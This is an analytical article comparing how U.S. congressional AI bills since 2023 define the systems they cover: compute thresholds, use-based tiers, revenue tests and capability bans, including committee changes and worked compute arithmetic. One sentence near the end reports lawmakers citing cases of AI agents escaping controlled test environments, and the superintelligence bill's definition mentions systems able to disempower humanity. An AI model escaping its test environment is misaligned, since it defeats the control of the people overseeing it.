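# How bills in Congress have defined frontier, advanced and critical-impact AI since 2023

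## How a bill decides which AI systems it covers

Since 2023, members of the United States Congress have proposed federal rules for only the most powerful or most dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The rules would create new duties for a small number of systems or companies, such as submitting to government tests or keeping the means to switch a model off. Most other AI software, including spam filters and film recommendations, would be unaffected. Each bill therefore has to define what it covers, and the definitions differ widely. Their labels ("frontier", "advanced", "critical-impact") have no settled technical meaning outside the bills. A system can be "advanced" under one bill because of the amount of computation used to train it, and "critical-impact" under another because of how a police department uses it.

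### What a coverage definition does

A coverage definition is the clause of a bill that decides which systems, developers or uses its duties apply to. In the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) introduced that September, coverage depends on a single number, the amount of computation used to train a system. A developer whose system took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train must join a testing program at the Department of Energy. If the Secretary of Energy asks, it must also hand over material such as code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It may not release the system unless it complies, and the penalty for a violation is at least $1 million a day. The bill places no duties on a developer whose system took 9 × 10^25 operations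 to train, even if that system turns out to be more dangerous than one above the threshold.

Bills usually have more than one test for coverage, because someone has to be responsible for the system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas), defines both the technology and the company it covers. The duty to be able to shut a system down applies only when both definitions are met. The act also exempts anyone who offers a system for personal, academic or non-commercial use only.

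A bill's coverage definition builds on a definition of AI itself, which sponsors often borrow. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the policy group Aspen Digital, traces almost all legal definitions of AI to four families, the oldest from a 2018 defense act. Most of these base definitions exclude very little, so which systems a bill covers depends almost entirely on its coverage definition.

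Adams and colleagues also argue in the handbook that Congress now has to get its definitions right the first time. They conclude that lawmakers can no longer leave the job to agencies because the Supreme Court, in *Loper Bright* (2024), ended judges' deference to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. That seems too strong, because the ruling concerns unclear statutes, and Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to change a definition. Several of these bills do so, to differing degrees. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would have no effect until Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

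### What the tests depend on

The earliest of the bills, the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, uses use-based categories, in which coverage depends on the decision or setting a system is used for, whatever its size. Senators John Thune (Republican, South Dakota) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat, Minnesota) introduced it in November 2023. Credit is on the bill's list of sensitive areas, so a small program that a bank uses to accept or refuse loan applications is a "high-impact" system if it poses a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights. The bank must then report to the Department of Commerce before deployment and every year afterwards. A stricter "critical-impact" tier, for uses such as critical infrastructure and criminal justice, requires risk assessments and certification. A very large chatbot that nobody puts to any listed use falls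 into neither tier.

Hawley and Blumenthal's 10^26 figure is a compute threshold, so it covers any system trained with more than that many operations, regardless of its use. A system that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train is "advanced" whether it drafts emails or designs proteins, but a bank's loan program trained with less compute than the threshold is not.

A bill can use dollar thresholds instead of measuring a system's size directly. The Kill Switch Act covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing and the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A start-up that developed a model with $150 million worth of computing but had $20 million in sales would therefore not be covered.

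A capability definition depends on what a system can do. Senator Bernie Sanders (Independent, Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat, Texas) use one in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of a bill they announced in September 2026. The bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy "artificial superintelligence", defined as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The term also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system's cost and size do not affect whether the ban applies to it.

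The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023*, from Representative Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia), includes a test based on how much a model is used. Its disclosure rules apply to companies whose model has more than 30,000 monthly users or produces more than 100,000 outputs a month, which are low thresholds for a public chatbot.

These tests also differ in when they can be applied, which matters for duties meant to take effect before release. A developer can work out its training compute before a training run begins. The bank's use of a loan program is settled only when the bank decides on it, possibly years after someone else built the model. A company selling its first product has no revenue from the previous year, so the Kill Switch Act as written could not cover it in its first year of sales, however capable its model. Capability can be tested only once a system exists, but the Sanders–Casar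 ban would also apply to development.

### Training compute and foundation models

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, made 10^26 operations the familiar threshold.

Developers rarely need to count operations one by one. For a language model the usual estimate is:

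training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside the model. A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. During training, each parameter is used for every token in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make the model's prediction, and in roughly four more operations to calculate how to adjust the parameter. The total is about six operations per parameter per token.

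Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just above the 10^26 threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the total is about 0.96 × 10^26, just below it. The formula is approximate, and for models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, only the active parameters count. A trillion-parameter model that uses a tenth of its parameters per token would therefore take about 10^25 operations for the same training data.

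The threshold counts total operations, which are easy to confuse with operations per second, the measure of a machine's speed. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Senator Mitt Romney (Republican, Utah) and four colleagues introduced, uses both units. It sets its model threshold at 10^26 operations and separately covers data centers with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Such a data center, at full theoretical speed, would reach the model threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall well short of theoretical speed, and at a third of it the job would take about five weeks.

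Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger because better methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing. Perhaps partly for that reason, most sponsors who use a compute threshold also describe the kind of model they mean, most often a foundation model. Adams and colleagues trace the term to Stanford in 2021. It means a model trained on broad data, built for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A language model trained on much of the public web, which companies then adapt to write code or summarize contracts, is a foundation model. A model trained only on mammograms that can only detect tumors is not, however much compute was used to train it.

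The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts), defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The act then sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a guide from Trahan's office, developers in each higher tier have the duties of the tiers below as well as their own.

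Whether a bill joins its conditions with "and" or "or" can matter as much as the numbers in them. Take a model that was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and can only forecast the weather. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers it, because compute is that bill's only condition. The FRONTIER Act does not, because the model is not a foundation model. The Romney bill does not cover it either, because it also requires a model to be general-purpose or designed for outputs on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. Joining conditions with "or" widens coverage. Under the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, the successor to Beyer's bill, a company has to publish if any one of four triggers is met, according to LegisLetter's summary of the act (2026): performance at levels that could pose serious risks, more than 10 million monthly users, more than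 10 million monthly downloads, or more than 10^26 operations.

### From draft to law

A bill's coverage definition can change at several points as the bill moves through Congress, so it matters which version a quotation comes from.

Some bills begin as a discussion draft, a text released for comment before its formal introduction. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* was at that stage on June 2, 2026, with the bill's number and purpose still blank on the first page. Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of that wider framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Obernolte's office.

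When a bill is introduced, it gets a number with the prefix H.R. in the House or S. in the Senate. The chamber then refers it to one or more committees, and most bills never get past this stage. According to LegiScan, a bill-tracking service, the House referred the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) to two committees on the day it was introduced: Energy and Commerce, and Science, Space, and Technology.

On July 31, 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee replaced the entire text of the Thune–Klobuchar bill and voted to report it, which means sending it to the full Senate, according to LegiScan's record. Senator Maria Cantwell formally reported the new version, now titled the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*, on December 18. The bill therefore has two sets of definitions, and the reported text prints the 2023 wording, marked as deleted, before the new wording.

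After a committee reports a bill, the full chamber may vote on it. Both chambers have to pass identical text before it goes to the President, who can sign it or veto it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto.

A bill has to pass within the two-year Congress in which it is introduced. When a Congress ends, every unfinished bill lapses, however far it had come. The 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, sixteen days after Cantwell reported the Thune–Klobuchar bill. Romney had introduced his bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, only on December 19, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, marks it as defunct. To try again, sponsors have to introduce a new bill under a new number, and they may change the definitions. Beyer's bill, introduced as H.R. 6881 in December 2023, came back as H.R. 8094 in March 2026 with the monthly-user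 trigger raised from 30,000 to 10 million. The change fits the aim of protecting small deployers and researchers, to which the office of Representative Sara Jacobs (2026) gave some weight. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

The table lists the bills by date. The Sanders–Casar proposal has no bill number because its sponsors had announced it but not yet introduced it as of mid-September 2026, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

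| Bill | Sponsors | Date introduced | Defined term | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3312, Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Sens. Thune, Klobuchar and others | November 15, 2023 | Critical-impact and high-impact AI system | Use |
| H.R. 6881, AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023 | Reps. Beyer, Eshoo | December 22, 2023 | Foundation model; covered entity | Audience, with model size and capability |
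| S. 5616, Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act | Sens. Romney, Reed, Jerry Moran, King, Hassan | December 19, 2024 | Covered frontier AI model | Training compute, with general or weapons-relevant design |
| S. 2938, Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Hawley, Blumenthal | September 29, 2025 | Advanced AI system | Training compute |
| H.R. 8094, AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026 | Rep. Jacobs among others | March 26, 2026 | Foundation model | Any of capability, users, downloads or training compute |
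| H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act | Reps. Obernolte, Trahan and four others | July 23, 2026 | Frontier model; large and very large frontier developer | Training compute, then revenue and spending |
| H.R. 9917, AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | July 23, 2026 | Covered technology; covered entity | Cost of computing and revenue |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Sanders, Rep. Casar | Announced September 3, 2026 | Artificial superintelligence | Capability |

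## Critical-impact AI in the Thune–Klobuchar bill of 2023

In November 2023 Fechner, a lawyer at the law firm Covington, wrote that the Thune–Klobuchar bill appeared to be one of the first bills with specific text on AI testing and use across industries. Its six original sponsors, all on the Senate Commerce Committee, said they wanted more accountability for the "highest-impact applications of AI" (*Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill*, a 2023 release from Thune's office). The bill's definitions accordingly contain no test of a model's size, cost or general ability.

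### High-impact systems

In the introduced text, a system is high-impact only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone specifically developed it with the intended purpose of making decisions.
- The decisions have "a legal or similarly significant effect" on a person's access to something.
- That something is housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance.
- The decisions pose a significant risk to constitutional rights or to safety.
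- The system is not solely for use by the Department of Defense or an intelligence agency.

The intended-purpose condition depends on what the developer built the system to do. If a landlord pastes rental applications into a general chatbot and rents to whoever it picks, the chatbot is not high-impact, because nobody developed it specifically to choose tenants. A dedicated screening program that picks the same tenants could be high-impact.

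The risk condition excludes still more. The bill defines significant risk as "a combination of" severity, high intensity, high probability and long duration in a risk of harm to people. Read literally, the risk must have all four qualities at once. A program that wrongly refuses one mortgage applicant in ten thousand may do severe and lasting damage to that person, but the probability is low. The bill also mentions constitutional rights, but the Constitution mostly restrains governments. A private bank that refuses a loan for a bad reason may break a lending statute, but it will rarely violate the Constitution, and a refused loan is not obviously a threat to safety. On a strict reading, the bank's loan program might not count as a high-impact system, even though it looks like the standard case of one.

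### Critical-impact systems

The critical-impact definition has the same risk condition and the same exclusion for defense and intelligence. It covers a system "used or intended to be used" to make decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on any of the following:

- the collection of biometric data, such as face scans, by identification systems without people's consent, whether live or after the fact
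- the direct management and operation of critical infrastructure and space-based infrastructure
- criminal justice

An AI system can be critical-impact because of how it is used, even if its builder never intended that use. For example, a general chatbot can qualify if a private probation company lets it decide which offenders to report for violations. The same chatbot cannot be high-impact when it is used to choose tenants, because it wasn't built for that purpose. The bill gives no reason for this difference, though the sponsors may have wanted the more serious tier to be defined more broadly.

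Parts of the definition look unfinished. The wording requires a system to make decisions that have a legal effect on the collection of biometric data, but a face-recognition camera collects that data without obviously making such decisions. The section on risk assessments also refers once to a "critical-impact foundation model", a term the bill never defines.

### Duties of deployers and developers

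The bill places most of its duties on deployers, the entities that use or operate an AI system internally or for third parties. A developer designs, codes, produces or owns a system and does not also deploy it. The bill exempts anyone who is "solely an end user" but does not define the term, which leaves some doubt about whether a bank that buys a finished loan program and runs it unchanged is a deployer or an end user.

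The deployer of a high-impact system must send the Secretary of Commerce a transparency report each year describing what the system is for, what data it takes in, how the deployer tested it and how the deployer will monitor it. The deployer must also send an update if it materially changes the system's purpose or the type of data the system uses. It must file the first report before deployment but does not have to wait for approval. If it fails to report, it has 15 days after a notice from the Secretary to comply before any penalty.

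The bill places the critical-impact duties on a "critical-impact AI organization", defined as a non-government deployer of such a system. In the criminal justice category, this means a police department that runs its own face-recognition software does not have to assess it, though a company that runs the same software for the department does. A city-owned water utility is not covered for the same reason.

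A critical-impact AI organization has to complete a risk assessment at least 30 days before making a critical-impact AI system publicly available, and update the assessment at least every two years. It has 90 days after finishing an assessment to report to the Secretary. An organization that finishes on the last permitted day could therefore send its report 60 days after release. The Secretary may ask for more information but may not stop the organization from offering the system to the public because of what the report contains.

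In addition to the assessment, the bill would require each organization to certify to the Secretary of Commerce that its critical-impact system complied with standards the department would issue for testing and verification. The department would have a year to write a plan for this process and could not issue standards before submitting the plan. A new standard would ordinarily take effect no sooner than 180 days after the department issued it. If the department used the full year, no standard would take effect until about eighteen months after enactment.

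A developer's main duty is to inform the deployers it supplies under a contract or license. It must give them an overview of the training data, the model's size and architecture, its known capabilities and risks, and guidelines on permitted and prohibited uses. Only deployers can be fined, up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction behind the violation, whichever is greater. The Secretary may also bar an organization from deploying a critical-impact system after an intentional violation.

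### What the committee changed in 2024

The reported text, which the Commerce Committee approved on July 31, 2024, keeps both tiers and most of the duties but rewrites nearly every element of the definitions.

| Element | Introduced November 15, 2023 | Reported December 18, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact: link to the use | Builder specifically developed the system for the decision | Deployer specifically deploys the system for the decision |
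| High-impact: role in the decision | Makes decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect | Makes the decision or substantially replaces human discretion |
| High-impact: domains | Housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, insurance | The same six and government services |
| Critical-impact: role in the decision | Makes decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect | Makes the decision, or substantially replaces or facilitates human discretion |
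| Critical-impact: biometrics | Collection without consent | Collection or analysis without consent |
| Critical-impact: infrastructure | Direct management and operation of critical and space-based infrastructure | Operational components in the direct management of critical infrastructure for transportation, energy, electricity, communications, manufacturing, or water and hazardous materials |
| Critical-impact: criminal justice | Criminal justice in general | Criminal justice actions of a government or its contractor |
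| Risk condition | Significant risk to constitutional rights or safety | Significant risk to safety, or a violation of constitutional rights (for high-impact systems, also of rights under federal law) |
| Significant risk | A combination of severe, intense, probable and long-lasting risk | Risk of high-impact, severe, intense or long-lasting harm, or a high probability of substantial harm |

The change from "developed" to "deployed" brings in the landlord's chatbot if the use carries the required risk. A tool that only ranks job applicants for a human recruiter may still fall outside the high-impact definition, which requires a system to make the decision or substantially replace human discretion. The critical-impact definition also covers systems that facilitate a human decision, so it could include a risk score that a judge reads before setting bail.

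The new definition of significant risk is close to what one advocacy group had requested. In May 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, published *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*. The institute objected to the original wording because most major AI risks, such as the failure of a system that manages critical infrastructure, are intense or lasting but improbable. It recommended deleting "a combination of" and changing "and" to "or". The committee approved the new definition eleven weeks later, though the advice may not have been the reason.

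By contrast, the committee raised the threshold for rights. The 2023 wording covered uses that posed a significant risk to constitutional rights, while the new wording covers only uses that violate them. A company would owe an assessment on that ground only after concluding that its own system broke the Constitution, and few companies will conclude that. For high-impact systems, the new wording also covers rights under federal law. This partly fixes the problem with private banks and landlords, because lending and housing statutes do bind them. The critical-impact definition does not cover those additional rights.

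The infrastructure category also became narrower. It does not include hospitals or payment systems, which federal policy counts as critical infrastructure, and it no longer includes space-based infrastructure.

Some changes outside the two main definitions affect coverage just as much. The 2023 bill timed the risk assessment by the date an organization made a system publicly available, which makes little sense for control software that a power company runs in-house. The reported text adds the date of deployment. Under that text, a company that substantially modifies a system or trains it on new data also counts as a deployer.

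The reported text defines an end user as an entity that buys a system from a deployer and does not substantially modify it, provided that the deployer files the required report or assessment. A vendor that operates a loan program for fifty banks could therefore file one report, and the banks would not have to file their own.

The committee also tried to deal with companies that both build and run their systems. Under the 2023 definitions, such a company is only a deployer. It would have all of a deployer's duties but would escape the duty to inform other companies that license the same model, so the institute overstated the problem when it said the company would have no obligations under the bill. A new section makes an entity that is both developer and deployer subject to both sets of duties. However, the definition of "developer" still excludes anyone who deploys the same system, so the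 two provisions are hard to reconcile, though the intention is clear.

### The case for defining by use

Thune began his floor speech of November 28, 2023, printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), with familiar examples of AI: Amazon's help chatbot, Netflix recommendations and the algorithms behind social media feeds. According to a 2023 release from his office, his bill would create guardrails for the "highest-risk AI applications". On this view, most AI needs no special federal oversight, and the exceptions are easiest to identify by what a system is used for. In a 2024 release from his office after the committee vote, Thune called for "basic rules of the road" that would protect consumers, help entrepreneurs and "limit government intervention".

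The sponsors also wanted to avoid licensing. According to MeriTalk's *Senators Unveil Certification Bill for High Impact AI*, they argued that self-certification with risk-based guardrails would cause fewer bottlenecks in the federal government and allow more innovation than licensing would. A use-based category helps with this because a company can release a new general model without approval, and only sensitive uses require paperwork.

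In endorsements that Thune's office collected, IBM vice chairman Gary Cohn praised the bill for ensuring "a level playing field for both open source and proprietary AI". That is consistent with the definitions, which don't distinguish between models anyone can download and models a company keeps on its own servers. IBM also has an interest in the bill, because it supplies AI to other businesses and the bill puts most of the duties on deployers.

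There is a good argument for use-based categories apart from what the sponsors said. A wrong decision about bail or a water supply does the same damage whether the software behind it is large or small, and much of the software that makes such decisions is too small to meet a compute threshold. A list of uses also has no number that goes out of date as hardware improves.

Many of these uses already have regulators, which can be an advantage or make the new category redundant. Under the reported text, the Secretary must treat a company as complying with the high-impact reporting rules if it manages risk in line with the rules or guidance of a relevant federal agency. Bank supervisors have long issued guidance on the models banks use, so high-impact status might change very little for a bank that already follows it.

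The Future of Life Institute accepted part of this case. It called the bill the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress and approved of matching the requirements to the level of impact. But it criticized self-certification, comparing it to companies "grading their own homework" and adding that nobody relies on it for airplanes. The airplane comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the Federal Aviation Administration delegates much certification work to manufacturers' own staff, though it does supervise them. The committee gave the Secretary a power to investigate and dropped the word "self-certification" from the heading, but companies would still certify their own systems.

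### Whether general-purpose systems fall outside

The institute objected that the categories themselves leave out advanced general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as large chatbots that people can put to many uses. It argued that any such system above some level of capability carries a risk of dangerous behavior that nobody trained it for. People may also use it for policing or to run a power grid, even if its developer didn't intend or expect that, and by then it is late to start evaluating the risks. The institute wanted the critical-impact category to include every general-purpose system more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and many models have since surpassed.

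Neither version of the bill excludes general-purpose systems. If a private water company connects a large general model to its pumps and uses it to make decisions about the direct management of critical infrastructure, the model is critical-impact if the risk is significant, and the company has to assess it. The model maker's duties are less clear. If it only licenses the model, it is a developer and has to give the water company information. If it runs the model on its own servers, it arguably "operates" the system for a third party, which would make it a deployer that must also assess the model.

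The gap appears when nobody has put the model to a listed use, as with a general chatbot on the day of its release. Its maker then has nothing to assess or certify. The gap remains if someone asks the chatbot for help with a chemical weapon, because weapons are not on either list, or if an attacker uses it to break into the water company's controls. That attack affects critical infrastructure, but neither the attacker nor any deployer is using the model for the "direct management" of it. As the bill is worded, the objection is therefore correct for misuse by individuals and for any danger that comes from the model itself.

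One of the institute's smaller proposals, to have the definitions cover reasonably expected uses as well as intended ones, would not close this gap. The institute argued that intent is hard to prove. That is a stronger objection to the 2023 high-impact definition, which depends entirely on intended purpose, than to the critical-impact definition, under which actual use is already sufficient. With the change, a developer that ought to expect water companies to adopt its model might have to consider that use before release. It would still have no obligations concerning weapons or hacking, because neither is a listed use. Only a category based on capability, size or some similar property of the model would cover them.

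The institute's own solution is also hard to apply, because the institute did not say how to measure whether a system is more capable than GPT-4, and the bill's other definitions do not help.

The committee left out advanced general-purpose systems, and in one respect the reported text covers them less than the original bill did. The 2023 bill separately required public websites that used generative AI to tell their users, with exceptions for small companies and non-profit research. The reported text limits this rule to platforms that mainly host content from their users, such as social networks, so a popular chatbot's own website would no longer need the notice.

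How much these faults matter depends on where one expects harm to come from. The bill is designed for banks, employers, utilities and police contractors that rely on a system's decisions. A use-based category is reasonable for those cases, and most of the faults are in the drafting. If the main danger is what a powerful model can do regardless of who uses it, better drafting of the same categories would not help.

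### "Critical decisions" and "high-risk" systems

The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Ron Wyden (Democrat, Oregon) and seven other senators introduced on June 25, 2025, is also use-based. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to require impact assessments of automated decision systems and of "augmented critical decision processes", which the bill defines as activities that rely on an automated decision system for a critical decision. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), critical decisions include those about education, employment, utilities, finances, health care, housing and legal services, as well as similarly consequential ones. EPIC has supported versions of the bill since it was first introduced in 2019.

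This list resembles the high-impact tier of the Thune–Klobuchar bill much more than the critical-impact one. The important difference is that the definition of a critical decision process has no separate risk condition, so it covers a lender's automated approval process whether or not the lender thinks it dangerous. The Future of Life Institute wanted something similar for S. 3312. It proposed presuming that systems with sensitive functions are risky and using the assessment to establish how risky. The Wyden bill does not address a general model that nobody uses for a critical decision. In early September 2026, LegiScan still listed the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* as pending in the Senate Commerce Committee.

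Senator Marsha Blackburn (Republican, Tennessee) combined a use-based category with another element in her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She announced an outline of the bill in *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on December 19, 2025, and the full text in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on March 18, 2026. In the draft's formal title, "TRUMP" stands for "The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance".

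A system is "high-risk" under the March draft if its deployment context creates a significant risk to health, safety, rights or economic security. The definition gives education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The FTC would determine which systems qualify, so the category could become much wider or narrower than either tier of the Thune–Klobuchar bill without new legislation.

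The duties are an odd fit for this definition. The draft does not define "provider", but it requires the provider of a high-risk system to pay for a yearly outside audit for discrimination by viewpoint or political affiliation. If the FTC classed the software that runs a water plant as high-risk, the audit would have to check it for political bias but not for whether it might contaminate the water.

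The earlier outline of the draft, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, listed "Frontier AI Model" and "High-Risk AI System" among the terms that applied to the whole bill, but the general definitions in the March text include neither. "High-risk" applies only to the section on bias audits and ethics training. Advanced AI has a separate provision, Title VI, which covers any "advanced artificial intelligence system" trained with more than 10^26 operations. Title VI shares this threshold with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, along with a Department of Energy testing program and a minimum penalty. Although its heading is "Risk-based framework for AI systems", coverage depends only on training compute, so a large chatbot with no listed use, which the Thune–Klobuchar bill leaves out, would have to go through testing if its training passed the threshold.

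## The first foundation-model and frontier-model definitions, 2023–2024

Two bills in the 118th Congress based coverage on properties of the model, so they could apply to a general chatbot before anyone put it to a sensitive use. Each drew on a different part of President Biden's Executive Order 14110. In December 2023, Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo (Democrat, California) adapted the order's description of a dangerous general model. A year later, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues adopted the order's compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

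### Foundation models in the 2023 transparency bill

Under the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023*, a foundation model is an AI model with all of these properties:

- Its training data is broad.
- It generally uses self-supervision, which means learning to predict parts of the data instead of learning from labels that people have added.
- It generally has at least 1 billion parameters.
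- It is applicable in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that could pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

A model still meets the definition if its developer has added safeguards that try to keep users away from the dangerous capabilities.

Most of this wording comes from the executive order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", quoted in a commentary by CNAS (2023), a Washington security think tank. Beyer and Eshoo lowered the order's minimum size from tens of billions of parameters to one billion and dropped its examples of serious risks. A billion parameters is small for a language model. Training one of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold.

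The bill's low thresholds, 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs, apply to nonprofits as well as companies. A tutoring service with 1,000 students who each ask five questions a day would pass the output threshold, with about 150,000 a month. The bill counts the model's users and outputs across all products, not just the company's own. Read literally, it therefore covers a two-person start-up whose recipe app has 50 users if the app runs on a widely used model, which the sponsors probably did not intend.

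Under the bill, the FTC could change the user and output thresholds by regulation, but not the parameter count or the risk clause. It first had to consult two federal science and standards offices.

The risk clause doesn't fit the bill's purpose well. The bill's findings cite inaccurate and biased answers about health, loans and housing, as well as three copyright lawsuits, including Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. The sponsors' announcement, in Falls Church News-Press' *Beyer, Eshoo Introduce Landmark AI Regulation Bill* (2023), also mentions information that would help people decide whether to act to protect copyrights. But an image generator trained on photographers' work is a foundation model under the bill only if it could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. One could argue that convincing fake pictures do that, but that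 danger has little to do with whether photographers should be able to learn where the training data came from.

The bill also has no procedure for deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to be covered. Each company would make the first judgment about its own model, and filing a disclosure would mean conceding that the model could pose a serious risk. That gives companies a reason to decide that they are not covered.

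The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiList, a bill-tracking site, lists no further action.

### The 2026 version

Beyer reintroduced the bill in March 2026 with Representatives Mike Lawler (Republican, New York) and Sara Jacobs (Democrat, California). The new text keeps the billion-parameter figure but moves the risk clause out of the definition of a foundation model. Dangerous capability is now one of four criteria, any of which is enough for coverage.

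| Element | H.R. 6881 (December 2023) | H.R. 8094 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Necessary for every foundation model | Sufficient for coverage, but not necessary |
| Risks that count | Security, national economic security, public health or safety | The same, plus consumer protection and civil rights |
| Audience | Over 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs | Over 10 million monthly users or 10 million monthly downloads |
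| Training compute | No threshold | Over 10^26 operations, including any later training by the same company |
| Open-source models | FTC to consider alternative rules | "Fully open-source" models exempt |
| Numbers the FTC may change | Users and outputs | Users, downloads and training compute |

This fixes the problem with image generators. The bill covers one with 12 million monthly users if it otherwise fits the definition of a foundation model, whether or not anyone thinks it is dangerous. If the start-up with the recipe app builds on a model whose provider already complies, it only has to link to that provider's disclosures and report any significant changes it makes.

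The danger trigger could still cover many small companies, because it now includes risks to consumer protection and civil rights and has no minimum number of users. If a general model with 2 billion parameters were good at ranking loan applicants, a task with obvious civil rights risks, its provider could be covered with only a few hundred users. That is hard to reconcile with protecting small deployers, which Jacobs' office listed among the bill's purposes.

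The exemption for open-source models is also unclear, because the bill does not define "fully open-source". If publishing the model weights is enough, the exemption removes most of the models that the download trigger would otherwise cover, and a developer could keep its training data secret by giving the model away. If "fully" requires publishing the training data too, the public loses little from the exemption. A smaller mistake is that the clause on updating thresholds still lets the FTC change a number of monthly outputs, although the bill no longer has an output trigger.

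Beyer told Bloomberg Government, in *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), that the sponsors had talked often with model developers and tried to minimize objections. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, objected that the bill seemed designed to create new ways to sue. That criticism applies better to the 2023 bill, which mentioned information that would help copyright owners enforce their rights. The 2026 bill calls for a "sufficiently detailed summary" of data sources and does not mention copyright, though plaintiffs could use such a summary.

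In early August 2026, the bill-tracking site PolicySoup still listed the bill as being in the Energy and Commerce Committee. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* reports that Beyer and nine other representatives urged House leaders the next month to advance it and other AI bills, citing cases of AI agents escaping from controlled test environments. The bill would require developers to disclose more about their testing but would not limit what they do in their own laboratories.

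### From the senators' framework to the Romney bill

In April 2024, Senators Romney, Jack Reed (Democrat, Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas) and Angus King (Independent, Maine) sent a letter and a two-page framework to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. In the letter, they acknowledged that AI could worsen disinformation, fraud and bias, but limited their proposal to four "extreme risks": biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024).

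Under the framework, a frontier model had to be trained using more than 10^26 operations, a figure the senators took from the executive order. It also had to be either broadly capable and general-purpose, or intended for use in bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a release from Reed's office, the framework was limited to models "still yet to be developed".

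The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) was a proposal for discussion, though AGORA's copy is mislabeled as enacted by the federal government. The senators asked for comments by May 17, and in December they introduced a bill with Senator Maggie Hassan (Democrat, New Hampshire).

Under the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a "covered frontier artificial intelligence model" has to meet three conditions:

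- Its training took more than 10^26 operations.
- It is either broadly capable, general-purpose and able to complete a variety of tasks, or designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities.
- It is accessible to users in the United States.

The bill's list of fields is wider than the framework's. For example, a model that only finds tumors in medical scans is not meant for bioengineering, but its outputs arguably relate to biology, so the bill could cover it if it exceeds the threshold.

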